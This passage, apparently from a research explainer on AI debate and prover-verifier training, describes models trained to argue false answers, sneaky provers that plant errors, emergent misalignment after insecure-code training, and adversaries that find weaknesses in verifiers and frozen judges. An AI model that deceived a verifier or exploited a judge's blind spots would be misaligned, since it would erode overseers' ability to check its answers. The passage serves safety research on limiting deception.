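Dubiński and colleagues found that, even after training with a clear label, prompts resembling the training instruction could bring out misaligned behaviour, including prompts with the opposite meaning. They also re-examined models trained to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for educational purposes. Earlier tests had found no wider misalignment in these models, but GPT-4.1 showed it when the test questions resembled the training prompts. The educational framing is uncomfortably close to the sneaky prover's prompt, which presented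 the planted error as a study aid. A label seems likely to reduce how far dishonesty spreads, but designers would still have to test the model with prompts that look like debates.

### Using a different model for the lies

Designers can avoid rewarding the deployed model for deception by giving the false side to a separate model. The attackers that Kirchner and colleagues trained could find a verifier's weaknesses even though they shared no weights with the helpful prover. A second model takes more computing power, and it may develop its own style of argument. The judge could then more easily learn to recognize that style instead of checking the evidence. The second model may also miss tricks that only the deployed model has learned.

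Kim and Lee's method partly avoids training models to defend false answers. The solver, which decides the answer, never has to defend a false one. But the translator plays both the honest and the deceptive role, so the model that explains the answer to people has also been trained to deceive a verifier.

Radhakrishnan suggested a training sequence that would let designers discard the debater first trained to argue for false answers. They would train a judge and a debater together on tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and use it to train a debater on a new task. The new debater would probably share no weights with the old one, but it would still argue for both answers through self-play. Designers could instead use the frozen judge to train an open consultant, which chooses its own answer. The deployed model would then never have had to argue for an answer it considered false,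 even though the judge had learned from debates in which one side was assigned to lie.

However, the new model may find weaknesses in the frozen judge that the old one missed. Designers would have to keep testing the judge with an adversary, on questions with known answers, and update it on the cases it gets wrong.
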